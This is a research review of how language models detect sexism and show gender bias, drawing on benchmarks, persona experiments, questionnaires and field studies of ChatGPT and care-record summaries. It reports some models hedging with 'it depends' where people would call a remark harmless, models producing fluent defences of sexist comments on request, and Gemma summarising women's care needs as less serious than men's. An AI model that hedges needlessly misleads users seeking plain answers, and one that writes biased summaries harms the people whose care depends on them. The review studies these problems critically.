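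*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 158 entries in a competition to identify sexist tweets reached an F1 of 0.82. Labelling every tweet sexist would score 0.57. The winner was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, that its team had trained further on the competition's tweets. That extra training seems to have mattered more than general ability. The team NYCU-NLP entered a smaller trained model, which scored 0.75, and two LLMs that received only a prompt, which scored 0.64 each.

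The 2026 edition of EXIST covers memes and videos but not tweets, so the 2025 results are the competition's latest for plain text.

EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) is Kirk and colleagues' collection of Reddit and Gab comments. Systems first decide whether a comment is sexist, then sort the sexist ones into four categories and finally into eleven narrower kinds. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports that strong earlier systems scored about 0.87, 0.72 and 0.55 on the three levels. A newer system in *SafeSpeech* (2025) beat the 2023 winner by 1% on the first level and 4% on the third. Progress on detecting sexism has therefore been slow, and identifying the kind of sexism remains much harder.

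EXIST and EDOS use different versions of F1, so the scores of 0.82 on EXIST and 0.87 on EDOS do not show that EDOS is easier. EXIST's tweet score is the F1 for the label "sexist" alone, while EDOS uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. In the GitHub example, GPT-4o's F1 is 0.86 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "neutral", so the same answers could score 0.86 under EXIST's method and 0.90 under EDOS's.

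Neither collection can show whether a model recognises sexism against men in general. EDOS's definition covers only sexism against women, and EXIST's organisers equate sexism with misogyny, as Fritzsche, Felser and Spranger (2025) point out in *COMFOR at EXIST 2025*.

### Speech against sexism

The EXIST competition labels a tweet "sexist" if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. One example from Plaza and colleagues is a tweet by a woman who dozed off on the subway and woke to find a stranger's hand on her leg. Her tweet gets the same label as tweets that insult women.

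Such tweets are common in the training data that Fritzsche and colleagues used, where the "sexist" label covers 1,617 tweets that are sexist in themselves, 501 that report sexism and 579 that condemn it. Reports and criticism make up 40% of these tweets. This broad label suits a researcher who wants to find every tweet about sexism. But a platform that used the winning system to delete posts would delete complaints along with abuse, even when the system's labels were correct by the competition's standard.

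In a second EXIST task, systems must tell the three kinds apart. The best macro-F1 was 0.57, and labelling every tweet "not sexist" would score 0.16. Plaza and colleagues treat confusing the three kinds as a less serious error than confusing sexist with non-sexist tweets. For a platform that deletes posts, confusing the kinds may be the more serious error, because mistaking a report for an attack silences the person who was attacked.

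In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci tested whether LLMs can recognise anti-sexist speech. They collected 1,343 tweets from 2022 about women in the UK Parliament, choosing dates around events likely to attract sexist comment. One was a newspaper story alleging that the Labour politician Angela Rayner had tried to distract the prime minister by crossing and uncrossing her legs. Annotators labelled 112 tweets sexist, 108 anti-sexist and 1,123 neither. Five freely downloadable models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, then classified the tweets using the same three labels under four different prompts.

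Mistral 7B did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.54. Labelling every tweet "neither" would have scored 0.30, so the model could tell the categories apart to some extent. But its accuracy with the same prompt was 82.0%, lower than the 83.6% from labelling every tweet "neither". Longer prompts with examples did not reliably improve results.

The models applied the "sexist" label too often, including to tweets that objected to sexism, such as one that accused Conservatives of having "resorted to misogynist slurs". They also made the opposite mistake, labelling "But she is the right gender" as anti-sexist when annotators had judged it sexist. Sexist and anti-sexist speech share much of their vocabulary and anger, and a person who objects to an insult often has to repeat it. But Dutta and Banducci's main scores average over all three labels, so they do not separately measure how often the models mistook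 anti-sexist speech for sexism.

Their labelling method also makes the scores hard to interpret. A single annotator labelled each of 833 tweets. Three annotators labelled each of the other 510, and where they disagreed, Dutta and Banducci kept the minority's label to preserve views that a majority vote would erase. A tweet that two annotators thought harmless and one thought sexist was therefore labelled sexist, so a model could agree with two of the three experts and still be marked wrong.

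However, the method does not account for the main finding. None of those 510 tweets was labelled sexist by some annotators and anti-sexist by others. The annotators disagreed about whether a tweet was neutral, whereas the models confused sexist tweets with anti-sexist ones.

Dutta and Banducci found little evidence that a platform could catch these mistakes by sending uncertain cases to a human. One of their measures of uncertainty, predictive entropy, was 4.99 or 5.00 for every model that had a result, whatever the label or prompt. They conclude that the models are about as confident when wrong as when right. The lack of variation might also mean that predictive entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty, but either way a moderator could not use it to decide which tweets to check.

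### Sexism without open hostility

Models also miss sexism that comes without insults. Luo and colleagues recorded the tone of each comment, and every LLM they tested, apart from Alpaca, missed misogyny more often when the tone was mild:

| Model | Hostile, English | Mild, English | Hostile, Chinese | Mild, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 9% | 7% | 20% |
| Baichuan | 5% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
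| ChatGLM | 8% | 18% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama | 37% | 41% | Not reported | Not reported |

The direction is consistent, but "mild" covers both flattering and neutral-toned comments, so the figures don't isolate benevolent sexism. A cleaner test would give a model hostile and benevolent versions of the same belief, as in the real estate experiment, and compare how often it recognises each as sexist.

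The 103 sexist GitHub comments that GPT-4o missed follow a similar pattern. They include 22 remarks about someone's appearance, 21 that discredited someone's ability and 16 that sexually objectified someone. But GPT-4o correctly identified 37 of 40 comments hostile to LGBTQ+ people, which tend to contain recognisable words. The missed comments included "another high school girl" and "added Mean Girls", which Dev and colleagues read as belittling. GPT-4o's stated reason for not flagging the second was that the phrase is neutral.

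GPT-4o may be right about the "Mean Girls" comment, since that is also the title of a film and a programmer could be adding it to a list. The original annotators took context into account, while the model judged each comment by itself. Some of the misses may therefore be due to missing context, which a better model could not supply either.

A video can be sexist even when its words are not. De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Classification*, tested models on 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube Shorts, about half of them sexist. The best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Given a transcript and still frames, it agreed with the human label on whether a video was sexist for 85.8% of the TikTok and BitChute videos and 83.6% of the YouTube ones. With the transcript alone, it agreed for 85.0% and 80.8%.

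Identifying the kind of sexism was harder, especially when it was objectification (portraying women as objects). Most models had an F1 below 0.30 for objectification on the TikTok and BitChute videos. One YouTube video advises men to be cold and calculating while showing sexualised images of women. In such videos, Claude tended to recognise the stereotype in the words but miss the objectification in the images. *MuSeD* (2025), an earlier study covering 400 of the same videos, also found that models struggle with implicit sexism that depends on cultural context and social norms.

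Human annotators struggled with objectification too. De Grazia and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For objectification in the TikTok and BitChute videos, it was 0.28 in one team of annotators and −0.01 in the other. When people agree this little, a model's low score may be due as much to unreliable labels as to the model. The collection is also almost useless for testing irony, because it contains only ten sexist videos that annotators considered ironic.

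### Words that trigger a label

A single word can cause a false alarm. Before LLMs, developers trained classifiers to recognise abuse from human-labelled examples. If "gay" appeared mostly in insults in those examples, the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. In 2018, Garg and colleagues described a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. These errors most affect the people the classifier is supposed to protect, because they use such words to describe themselves.

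LLMs take far more context into account, but individual words can still mislead them. GPT-4o flagged a GitHub comment as an attempt to dominate someone because it contained "slave", although the writer apparently meant the "master–slave" arrangement in software. It also classed a joke that a pizza was "not gay enough" as hostile to LGBTQ+ people. Dev and colleagues report that words linked to LGBTQ+ identities were enough to trigger this label in several comments that the annotators had classified as sexual harassment.

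GPT-4o agreed with annotators that the comments they had labelled as sexual harassment were harmful, but the identity word changed the kind of harm it reported. Such a word does not always lead GPT-4o to report harm. It labelled "You too can be lesbian" as neutral, although annotators considered it harmful. The collection hardly tests the problem, because few comments about code are likely to mention anyone's gender or sexuality, so the low rate of false alarms (six in 1,000 neutral comments) offers little reassurance.

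Luo and colleagues give an example from Chinese that concerns gender more directly. A comment mentioned only men but expressed contempt for women. Most of the models recognised the misogyny, but most also labelled the comment as misandry, which suggests that the word "men" influenced them.

A proper test would swap words in a harmless sentence, such as "My new manager is a woman", and count how often a model flags each version as sexist. No published study appears to have done this with a current LLM. The swaps could plausibly affect judgements of sexism, because changing pronouns and demographic labels in sentences from the ETHICS dataset shifted LLMs' judgements of fairness.

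### When the labels are disputed

All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, which depend on how each dataset defines sexism. EXIST labels the subway tweet sexist, while De Grazia and colleagues' rules would class it as non-sexist because it reports sexism. A high score therefore shows only that a model's answers fit one dataset's definition.

Some labels are open to question even under their own definition. Dutta and Banducci list a sarcastic tweet as a case of sexism that the models missed. The tweet calls a politician an "excellent judge of character" about to pick the cabinet, and the models labelled it "neither". Without more context, many readers would probably agree with that label, but the scoring counts it as an error.

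Disputed labels also limit how finely a test can rank models. If a second, equally careful panel of annotators would reverse 10% of the labels, a model that matched that panel perfectly would be only 90% accurate by the first panel's labels. In EXIST's 2025 results, the first and fifth entries were 0.02 apart in F1, a difference that could easily depend on who did the labelling. Leaving out the tweets on which annotators split evenly makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it also removes the cases where a platform most needs to know what a model will do.

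Labelled collections have a further weakness for measuring gender bias, because they contain different remarks about women and about men. If a model misses more of the remarks about men, those remarks may simply be subtler. A gender-swap test avoids this problem. Labels also cannot reveal a bias that the annotators share with the model, such as the blind spots of Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers.

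## Comparisons of model and human judgements of sexism

Researchers usually score models against the majority vote of human judges, which discards minority opinions. They can instead keep every answer and compare a model with the full range of answers, or with women and men separately. This can show whose judgements the model's resemble and whether it gives the same kinds of reasons as people do, but it can't settle which judgements are correct.

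### Why people disagree

People use different criteria to judge whether something is sexist. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) asked 104 people in the United States whether everyday scenarios were sexist, and why. Some considered the harm to the target, some considered what the speaker had meant, and others argued that a remark can't be sexist if it is true. A clumsy compliment may be harmful but well meant, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it is sexist.

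Training and guidelines do not remove these differences. The 19 women who labelled the EDOS collection worked from shared rules, and many had similar backgrounds, yet they often disagreed about subtle cases. Of the 12 who answered a survey by Kirk and colleagues, 11 were aged 30 or under and seven had been targets of online sexism. Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, took comments whose final label was "sexist" and counted how often the three annotators of each comment gave different answers. The annotators disagreed on 30.5% of comments with casual slurs or insults, 61.7% of those claiming fixed differences between the sexes, and 72.5% of backhanded compliments. There are only 91 backhanded compliments, but the order fits the psychological evidence that benevolent sexism is hard to recognise.

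A soft label records such disagreement as a number:

*Soft label = annotators who answered "sexist" ÷ all annotators*

If four of six people call a tweet sexist, its soft label is 0.67, while a majority vote would label it "sexist". The soft label does not show why people disagreed. A ​soft label of 0.5 could come from six people who all found the tweet borderline, or from three who were certain it was sexist and three who were certain it was not.

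### How EXIST collected its labels

The EXIST 2024 competition reused the previous year's tweets, each of which had been labelled by six people, a woman and a man from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over). According to *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024), the annotators came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and followed guidelines from gender experts. *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organisers provide all the labels and let teams submit probabilities instead of definite labels. Of the 412 entries that year, 174 gave probabilities.

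Women and men called almost the same share of the 7,958 publicly labelled tweets sexist (45.9% and 45.2%), according to *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025). Chance could explain that difference. The difference by age was slightly larger, with people aged 18–22 calling 43.6% of tweets sexist and the two older groups about 46.5%.

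Women and men flagged similar numbers of tweets, but not always the same ones. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.477 between women and men. This does not show that gender causes the disagreement, because agreement between age groups was about as low (0.436 to 0.463), and two women may disagree as often as a woman and a man do.

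Judgements of sexism seem to depend more on the individual than on demographic group. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) studied the 348 people who labelled the English tweets. The most lenient annotator labelled 10.5% of their assigned tweets as sexist, and the strictest 93%. When the researchers sorted annotators into three clusters by how they labelled, each cluster had close to equal numbers of women and men. Age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict the clusters either. They also cite earlier work in which demographic traits explained only about 8% of the variation in sexism labels.

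The range from 10.5% to 93% probably overstates how much people differ, because each group of six labelled its own batch of about 57 tweets and some batches may have contained more sexism. The design also limits comparisons between a model and a demographic group because, for example, one woman's answer on each tweet represents all women aged 46 or over.

### Whose labels the models match

Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, with these annotators on the same 7,958 tweets. They used the share of "yes" among a model's six answers about a tweet as the model's soft label, and correlated these labels with the human ones. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

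In one condition, all six prompts were the same. In the others, which used persona prompting, each prompt included the traits of one annotator, such as gender, age or country. For these conditions, the table compares the answers given as a woman with women's labels, and the answers given as a man with men's labels.

| Model | Persona | All six annotators | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.587 | 0.546 | 0.520 |
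| Llama | Gender | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.381 |
| Llama | Gender and age | 0.522 | 0.481 | 0.460 |
| Llama | Gender, age and country | 0.555 | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| Gemini | None | 0.610 | 0.563 | 0.543 |
| Gemini | Gender | 0.623 | 0.562 | 0.542 |
| Gemini | Gender and age | 0.588 | 0.538 | 0.520 |
| Gemini | Gender, age and country | 0.552 | 0.502 | 0.477 |

The models' judgements correlated more strongly with women's labels than with men's in seven of the eight rows, but the difference was only about 0.02 to 0.03. The correlations with all six annotators were higher than those with either gender, as one would expect, because averaging more people's labels reduces the effect of individual quirks.

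The wording of the prompt might have caused the models to agree more with women than with men. The prompt required a "no" if a tweet did not "show prejudice against, undermine, or discriminate against women", so an insult aimed at men would count as not sexist. If men are more likely than women to label such insults sexist, this definition would lower the models' agreement with men.

The prompt's definition of sexism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues used the same tweets with a prompt that did not define sexism as something done to women. All five of their models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, still agreed more with women's labels than with men's.

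Another possibility is that women agreed with one another more than men did. Their labels would then contain less noise, so any competent classifier would match them better than men's. Comparing agreement among women with agreement among men would test this.

Women and men flagged nearly the same share of tweets, so a model that reproduced women's labels perfectly would flag only 0.7 percentage points more tweets than one that reproduced men's. A closer match with women's labels therefore doesn't mean that a model favours women in its verdicts. For those who think the affected group's experience should define sexism, that closer match is a merit.

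### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama matched the annotators best when it had no persona. Its correlation with their judgements was 0.587 without a persona, 0.555 with the best persona, and 0.413 when it was told only the gender. These results are discouraging for platforms hoping to get something like six opinions of a post by asking one model to judge it as six different people.

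Gemini did slightly better with a gender persona (0.623) than without one (0.610). But answering as a woman or a man did not bring its answers closer to that gender's labels. The small gain may have come from averaging answers to two different prompts, rather than from the personas reflecting how women and men judge.

Llama's poor results with personas were partly due to the wording of the prompt. A different instruction for adopting the persona raised its gender-only result from 0.413 to 0.459, still well below its result with no persona. The researchers also counted refusals as "sexist" answers and used English prompts even for Spanish tweets. Larger models might follow personas better.

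The five models that Magnossão de Paula and colleagues tested were mostly larger, and the results were no more encouraging. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, with agreement with women's labels first and men's second:

| Model | No persona | Answering as a woman | Answering as a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.415 / 0.371 | 0.398 / 0.358 | 0.404 / 0.360 |
| GPT-4 | 0.365 / 0.325 | 0.401 / 0.360 | 0.372 / 0.336 |
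| GPT-4o | 0.228 / 0.191 | 0.234 / 0.198 | 0.213 / 0.172 |
| Mistral Small | 0.353 / 0.310 | 0.363 / 0.326 | 0.330 / 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.378 / 0.345 | 0.372 / 0.337 | 0.382 / 0.347 |

GPT-4 agreed with men more when it answered as a woman (0.360) than when it answered as a man (0.336). For every model, the persona that agreed more with women also agreed more with men. The personas changed how well the models matched people in general, but the gap between the models' agreement with women and with men stayed at about 0.04 throughout.

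Many of the changes are also too small to trust. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues report confidence intervals narrower than 0.001, which seems implausible for 7,958 tweets. By a rough calculation, each figure could be off by 0.01 or more.

Age personas had equally inconsistent effects. Prompting the models to answer as a member of an age group increased GPT-4's agreement with that group but reduced GPT-4o's, and this held for all three age groups.

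The failure of gender personas may be due as much to the annotators as to the models. Women and men flagged tweets at nearly the same rate, and demographic traits explain little about how someone labels, so there is little gender difference for a model to reproduce. A model that changed its answers a lot when told to be a man would probably be reproducing a stereotype of men's opinions.

Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini three personas, each describing how a cluster of annotators labels rather than who they are, and took a majority vote. Without personas, three copies of the model agreed on 96.8% of tweets and called only about 15% sexist, compared with 39% for the human majority. The personas reduced agreement to 79.2%, but the macro-F1 of the majority vote rose only from 64.7 to 68.3 out of 100. Training a copy on each cluster's labels raised it to as much as 89.9, so examples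 of annotators' decisions apparently convey much more than descriptions of their standards.

These results add to the doubts about whether the country personas in Sharma and colleagues' Reddit study reflect the judgements of people in those countries.

### The reasons people and models give

People and language models can reach the same judgement about sexism for different reasons. To study these reasons, Aoyagui and colleagues collected 101 ambiguous scenarios of subtle sexism from online forums. Each of 104 participants judged five or six scenarios, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B judged every scenario three times.

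The researchers gave each answer one stance, such as "sexist" or "it depends", and recorded whose perspective the writer considered. Considering harm to a person or group counted as the victim's perspective, considering what the accused person intended counted as the perpetrator's, and bringing in the writer's own beliefs or experience counted as the decision-maker's. An answer could include several perspectives or none.

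| | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance: sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Stance: not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Stance: it depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Victim's perspective | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Perpetrator's perspective | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Decision-maker's perspective | 14% | 38% | 11% | 2% | 4% |

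The three newer models judged scenarios to be sexist about as often as people did, or somewhat more often. But they judged far fewer scenarios to be not sexist (9 to 12%, compared with 38% for people), and often answered "it depends" instead. Someone who describes a harmless remark to such a model may therefore get a hedged answer where most people would have said it was fine.

The newer models also discussed harm to the victim five or six times as often as people did. Length accounts for some of this difference, since many people wrote one short sentence and the models wrote paragraphs. But longer answers should include every perspective more often, and the perpetrator's perspective appeared in 28% of people's answers and only 34 to 43% of the models'. The models therefore seem to emphasise harm more than people do, although the coding also counts stock phrases about perpetuating stereotypes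 as discussion of harm.

These figures do not show whether the models assume that victims are women, because the coding allows victims of any gender and Aoyagui and colleagues did not count how many were women. One of GPT-3's answers, for example, was an objection to the idea that men cannot be good babysitters. A model's answers could take the victim into account 95% of the time and still treat male and female victims alike. Repeating the count on gender-swapped scenarios would show whether the model treats them differently.

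GPT-3's answers referred to personal experience more than people's did, and one described the model as a mother of three daughters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the first person mainly to say that an AI has no personal opinions. These models date from 2020 to 2024, and they differ enough that the percentages may not hold for current models.

In 71 to 75% of scenarios, the newer models raised at least one perspective that no human answer had, usually the victim's. Aoyagui and colleagues therefore suggest choosing or fine-tuning models according to the stances and perspectives they tend to take, so that a model adds perspectives its user would have missed. For example, a person who already focuses on harm might benefit more from a model that brings up intention. They did not test whether this leads to better or less biased decisions.

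### Arguments for either verdict

A model's reasons are also easy to change. Guo and colleagues had eight models argue that each of 2,140 subtly sexist comments from the EDOS collection was sexist, and then that it was not. The models had to base their arguments on six moral values that some psychologists use to describe moral reasoning: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

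All eight models both criticised and defended the comments, including those they had classified as sexist. Another model, Anthropic's Claude-2, declined to defend the comments. GPT-3.5 mostly appealed to care and equality when it criticised a comment, and to values such as loyalty and authority when it defended one. Some defences made no sense. For example, LLaMA-2 defended a comment calling women "accessories" by writing that the phrase "recognizes their value and worth as human beings".

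Six people rated 600 pairs of comments and arguments. Depending on the model, they found the defences at least somewhat helpful for understanding the other side in 78 to 94% of cases, and the criticisms in 71 to 92%. The raters said they found it hard to think of defences themselves.

The experiment shows that these models could argue either side on request, but not which side they would take if asked neutrally. A convincing explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right. For example, a manager who asks a model why a remark was not sexist may get a fluent defence of it, and the employee who complained could reword the question and get an equally fluent argument that it was sexist.

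It is easier to argue that a comment is sexist than to defend it. When GPT-4 graded arguments on both sides, it gave the defences lower marks. To check whether safety training explained this, Guo and colleagues had models argue about comments that annotators had judged not sexist, and the case for "sexist" was still easier to make. A reviewer who goes by the quality of the argument could therefore become more likely to find sexism in harmless remarks.

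### Sexism questionnaires

Some researchers give models the questionnaires that psychologists give people, instead of individual cases to judge. The best known is Glick and Fiske's Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." Higher scores mean more sexist attitudes.

A model's score may not be stable. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4 averaged 2.22 at a temperature of 0, 2.57 at 0.5 and 3.12 at 1. The paper suggests that GPT-4's developers may have suppressed undesirable answers that a higher temperature lets through. Another possible explanation is that the model's most likely answers are near the bottom of the scale, so most random variation is upwards.

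The order of the answer options can matter even more. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the inventory to 17 models and then reversed the options. This does not change the meaning, so the models' answers should have stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%, but Llama 3.1 8B kept only 27% and Qwen 2.5 7B 19%.

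Jung and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted anything. Each model wrote reference letters for 24 women, all called Kelly, and 24 men, all called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words from five categories. Three are stereotypically male, such as words about ability, and two are stereotypically female, such as words about warmth. For a female category, they calculated:

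*Odds = words in the category ÷ all other words*

*Odds ratio = odds in women's letters ÷ odds in men's letters*

If warm words make up 2% of the text about women and 1.6% of the text about men, the ratio is (2 ÷ 98) ÷ (1.6 ÷ 98.4), or about 1.26. For the male categories, the figure for men is divided by the figure for women, so a ratio above 1 always indicates stereotyped language. The model's sexism score for the letters is the average of the ratios for the five categories.

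Models with lower scores on the questionnaire tended to write more stereotyped letters, the opposite of what would be expected if the questionnaire worked as it does for people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit".

The negative direction is tentative. It comes from only 16 models, as one other could not follow the instructions for the letters. The list of warm words also includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "She impressed her tutors" contains a warm word and "He impressed his tutors" does not. This grammatical difference raises the score, so differences between models may partly reflect how often they use pronouns.

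The more modest conclusion, that the questionnaire failed to predict behaviour, has better support. Jung and colleagues, who did not use the word list, found a similar mismatch between models' answers to a racism questionnaire and the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users. GPT-4's violence ratings are also consistent with this conclusion, since their gender gap disappeared when Fulgu and Capraro asked the model for a direct ranking.

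This may be partly because the questionnaire's purpose is obvious. Its blunt statements about women resemble the content that developers train models to reject, unlike a request for a reference letter. The format also matters, because choosing a number on a scale is unlike most of what people ask a model to do. A person's answers and behaviour are thought to reflect the same attitudes, but a model can learn to disagree with sexist statements without changing how it writes or judges.

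Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. This is some evidence that the questionnaire is valid, but a general tendency to reject offensive statements would produce the same pattern.

The inventory also cannot measure gender bias in verdicts, even with better wording, because its statements are only about women. Such bias is a difference in how a model treats a woman and a man in the same situation. A model could reject every hostile statement in the inventory and still blame men more than women for the same act.

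The benevolent half of the inventory is more relevant, because it covers the belief that women need protection. But a model could reject that belief in general and still rate a particular woman as needing more protection than a man in the same situation. All four of the models Sharma and colleagues tested gave such ratings. Jung and colleagues studied letters rather than verdicts, so the evidence on verdicts is indirect. Giving the same models both the inventory and a gender-swap test would show how well, if at all, a low inventory score predicts unbiased verdicts.

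## Evidence from real records and systems in use

Most of the tests so far used texts that researchers wrote or edited, and nobody relied on the answers. Field evidence can show whether the same biases appear in real requests, how often, and whether they affect people. Little of this evidence concerns sexism directly, and the closest studies use chats with ChatGPT, requests for help with workplace writing, and the care records of older people.

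### Users' names in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can remember a user's name and draw on it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name changes the answers. They took 1.1 million English prompts that paying users had sent up to January 2024 and had six OpenAI models answer them as if the user had a typical woman's or a typical man's name.

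GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs without being shown which name went with which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. One prompt asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would count as a harmful stereotype.

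Chance also produces such pairs. A model that gives each answer half the time, whatever the name, will produce a stereotyped pair 25% of the time and the reverse another 25%. The researchers therefore subtracted one from the other:

*Net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it*

On a random sample of chats, the rate was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when it wrote stories, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. In the ECE prompt, changing "5" projects to "some" removed the difference between the names.

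At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats. A rough upper limit is therefore 0.1% of 15%, or 150 chats in a million. That is rare for any one user, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI tested its own product with its own model as the judge, on private data that outsiders can't check. The judge seems reliable, at least for gender. On 50 pairs of answers to public prompts, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating, and a rival company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well (0.85).

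The low rate is compatible with the experiments on blame, because Eloundou and colleagues varied only the user's gender, by changing the name. They didn't vary the opponent's gender, which mattered far more than the narrator's in Sharma and colleagues' Reddit disputes. Eloundou and colleagues also measured recognisable stereotypes, and an answer that blames a man slightly more firmly might not count as one. The nine areas they examined separately, which range from travel to law, don't include personal relationships.

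The study also compared the finished versions of four models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the post-training stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. Stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower in the finished versions. In Qwen3, by contrast, post-training widened the gap between how much the model blamed men and women in couples. Both results can be right, because developers know to look for answers that steer women towards nursing but may never have checked whether their model judges boyfriends more harshly than girlfriends.

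OpenAI used a later version of the test on GPT-5.6 in 2026. The user gives a name at the start of the conversation and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. The test has over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. OpenAI divides the result by 10 to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

That choice of prompts makes comparisons with GPT-4o mini hard to interpret. Some of that model's high rates will have been due to chance, so another model could score better on these prompts without being less biased overall. A newer model could also have biases on prompts that GPT-4o mini handled well, and the test would miss them. Dividing by 10 assumes that the prompts are ten times as hard as normal traffic for every model.

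### Requests in a woman's or a man's style

Women and men differ on average in how they write, so a test that changes only the user's name can't detect a bias that depends on those differences. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, examines writing style.

One study used 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women and one without them. The features were hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". GPT-4 and three smaller models, from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, then answered both versions.

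Requests in the woman-associated style tended to get replies with shorter words and a lower reading level. GPT-4's replies were also less formal for all three kinds of document. But telling GPT-4 to sign off with a common man's or woman's name had virtually no effect, so a company that tested its chatbot only with names would have missed these differences.

Plainer writing isn't necessarily worse, especially in an email. GPT-4's replies to the two styles didn't differ significantly in politeness, or on a word-based measure of confidence and authority. But *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked an AI which replies seemed more authoritative and competent, it usually picked the replies to the man-associated style. The paper calls this comparison preliminary, and people might judge the replies differently.

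Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were just copying the user's tone, and found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. But rewriting the requests may have changed more than their tone. In their example, one request is "Compose an email" and the other is "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second begins with an offer to help, followed by a draft. Unless the researchers removed such openings before scoring, they would make the reply less formal even if the email itself were just as formal.

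The effect on ordinary users is probably smaller than in the experiment. Only about 5% of real WildChat requests contained a hedge and under 1% a tag question, while the rewriting put several of these features into one request. Human raters gave the rewritten requests 3.84 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.37 for real ones. The study had no data on the gender of the original writers, so it shows a bias against a style that men also use.

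Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat this style as a sign of gender, but their analysis of a small Llama model gives limited support for that. The model processed the writing style and the gender of the name at the same stage, but largely independently. A model could be responding to the hedging itself rather than to any gender it suggests.

Hedged wording could also affect how a model assesses complaints, although the study didn't test them. Someone who writes "I think he was maybe putting me down" might get a different assessment from someone who reports the same remark bluntly. A gender-swap test would miss this difference because it changes the pronouns but leaves the hedges in place.

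### Summaries of care records

Social workers' notes on one person can span decades, and some councils in England use LLMs to summarise them. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether LLMs summarise such notes differently when only the person's gender changes. The notes came from a London council and described the needs of older people, whose average age was 82.5.

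Rickman used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped copy of each note and kept only the 617 pairs whose sentences matched in number and length, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two models from 2019, BART and T5, then summarised both versions of each note at six maximum lengths.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between women and men in topics or individual words. Gemma's showed many. The table gives the number of times certain words appeared in its 3,702 summaries for each gender:

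| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Summaries about men contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than those about women. The wording differed more. Gemma often began a woman's summary with "the text describes" her needs, whereas the man's version stated his needs directly. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had "health complications". In another, it described the man as unable to access the community and the woman as able to manage her daily activities "despite" her mobility and memory problems.

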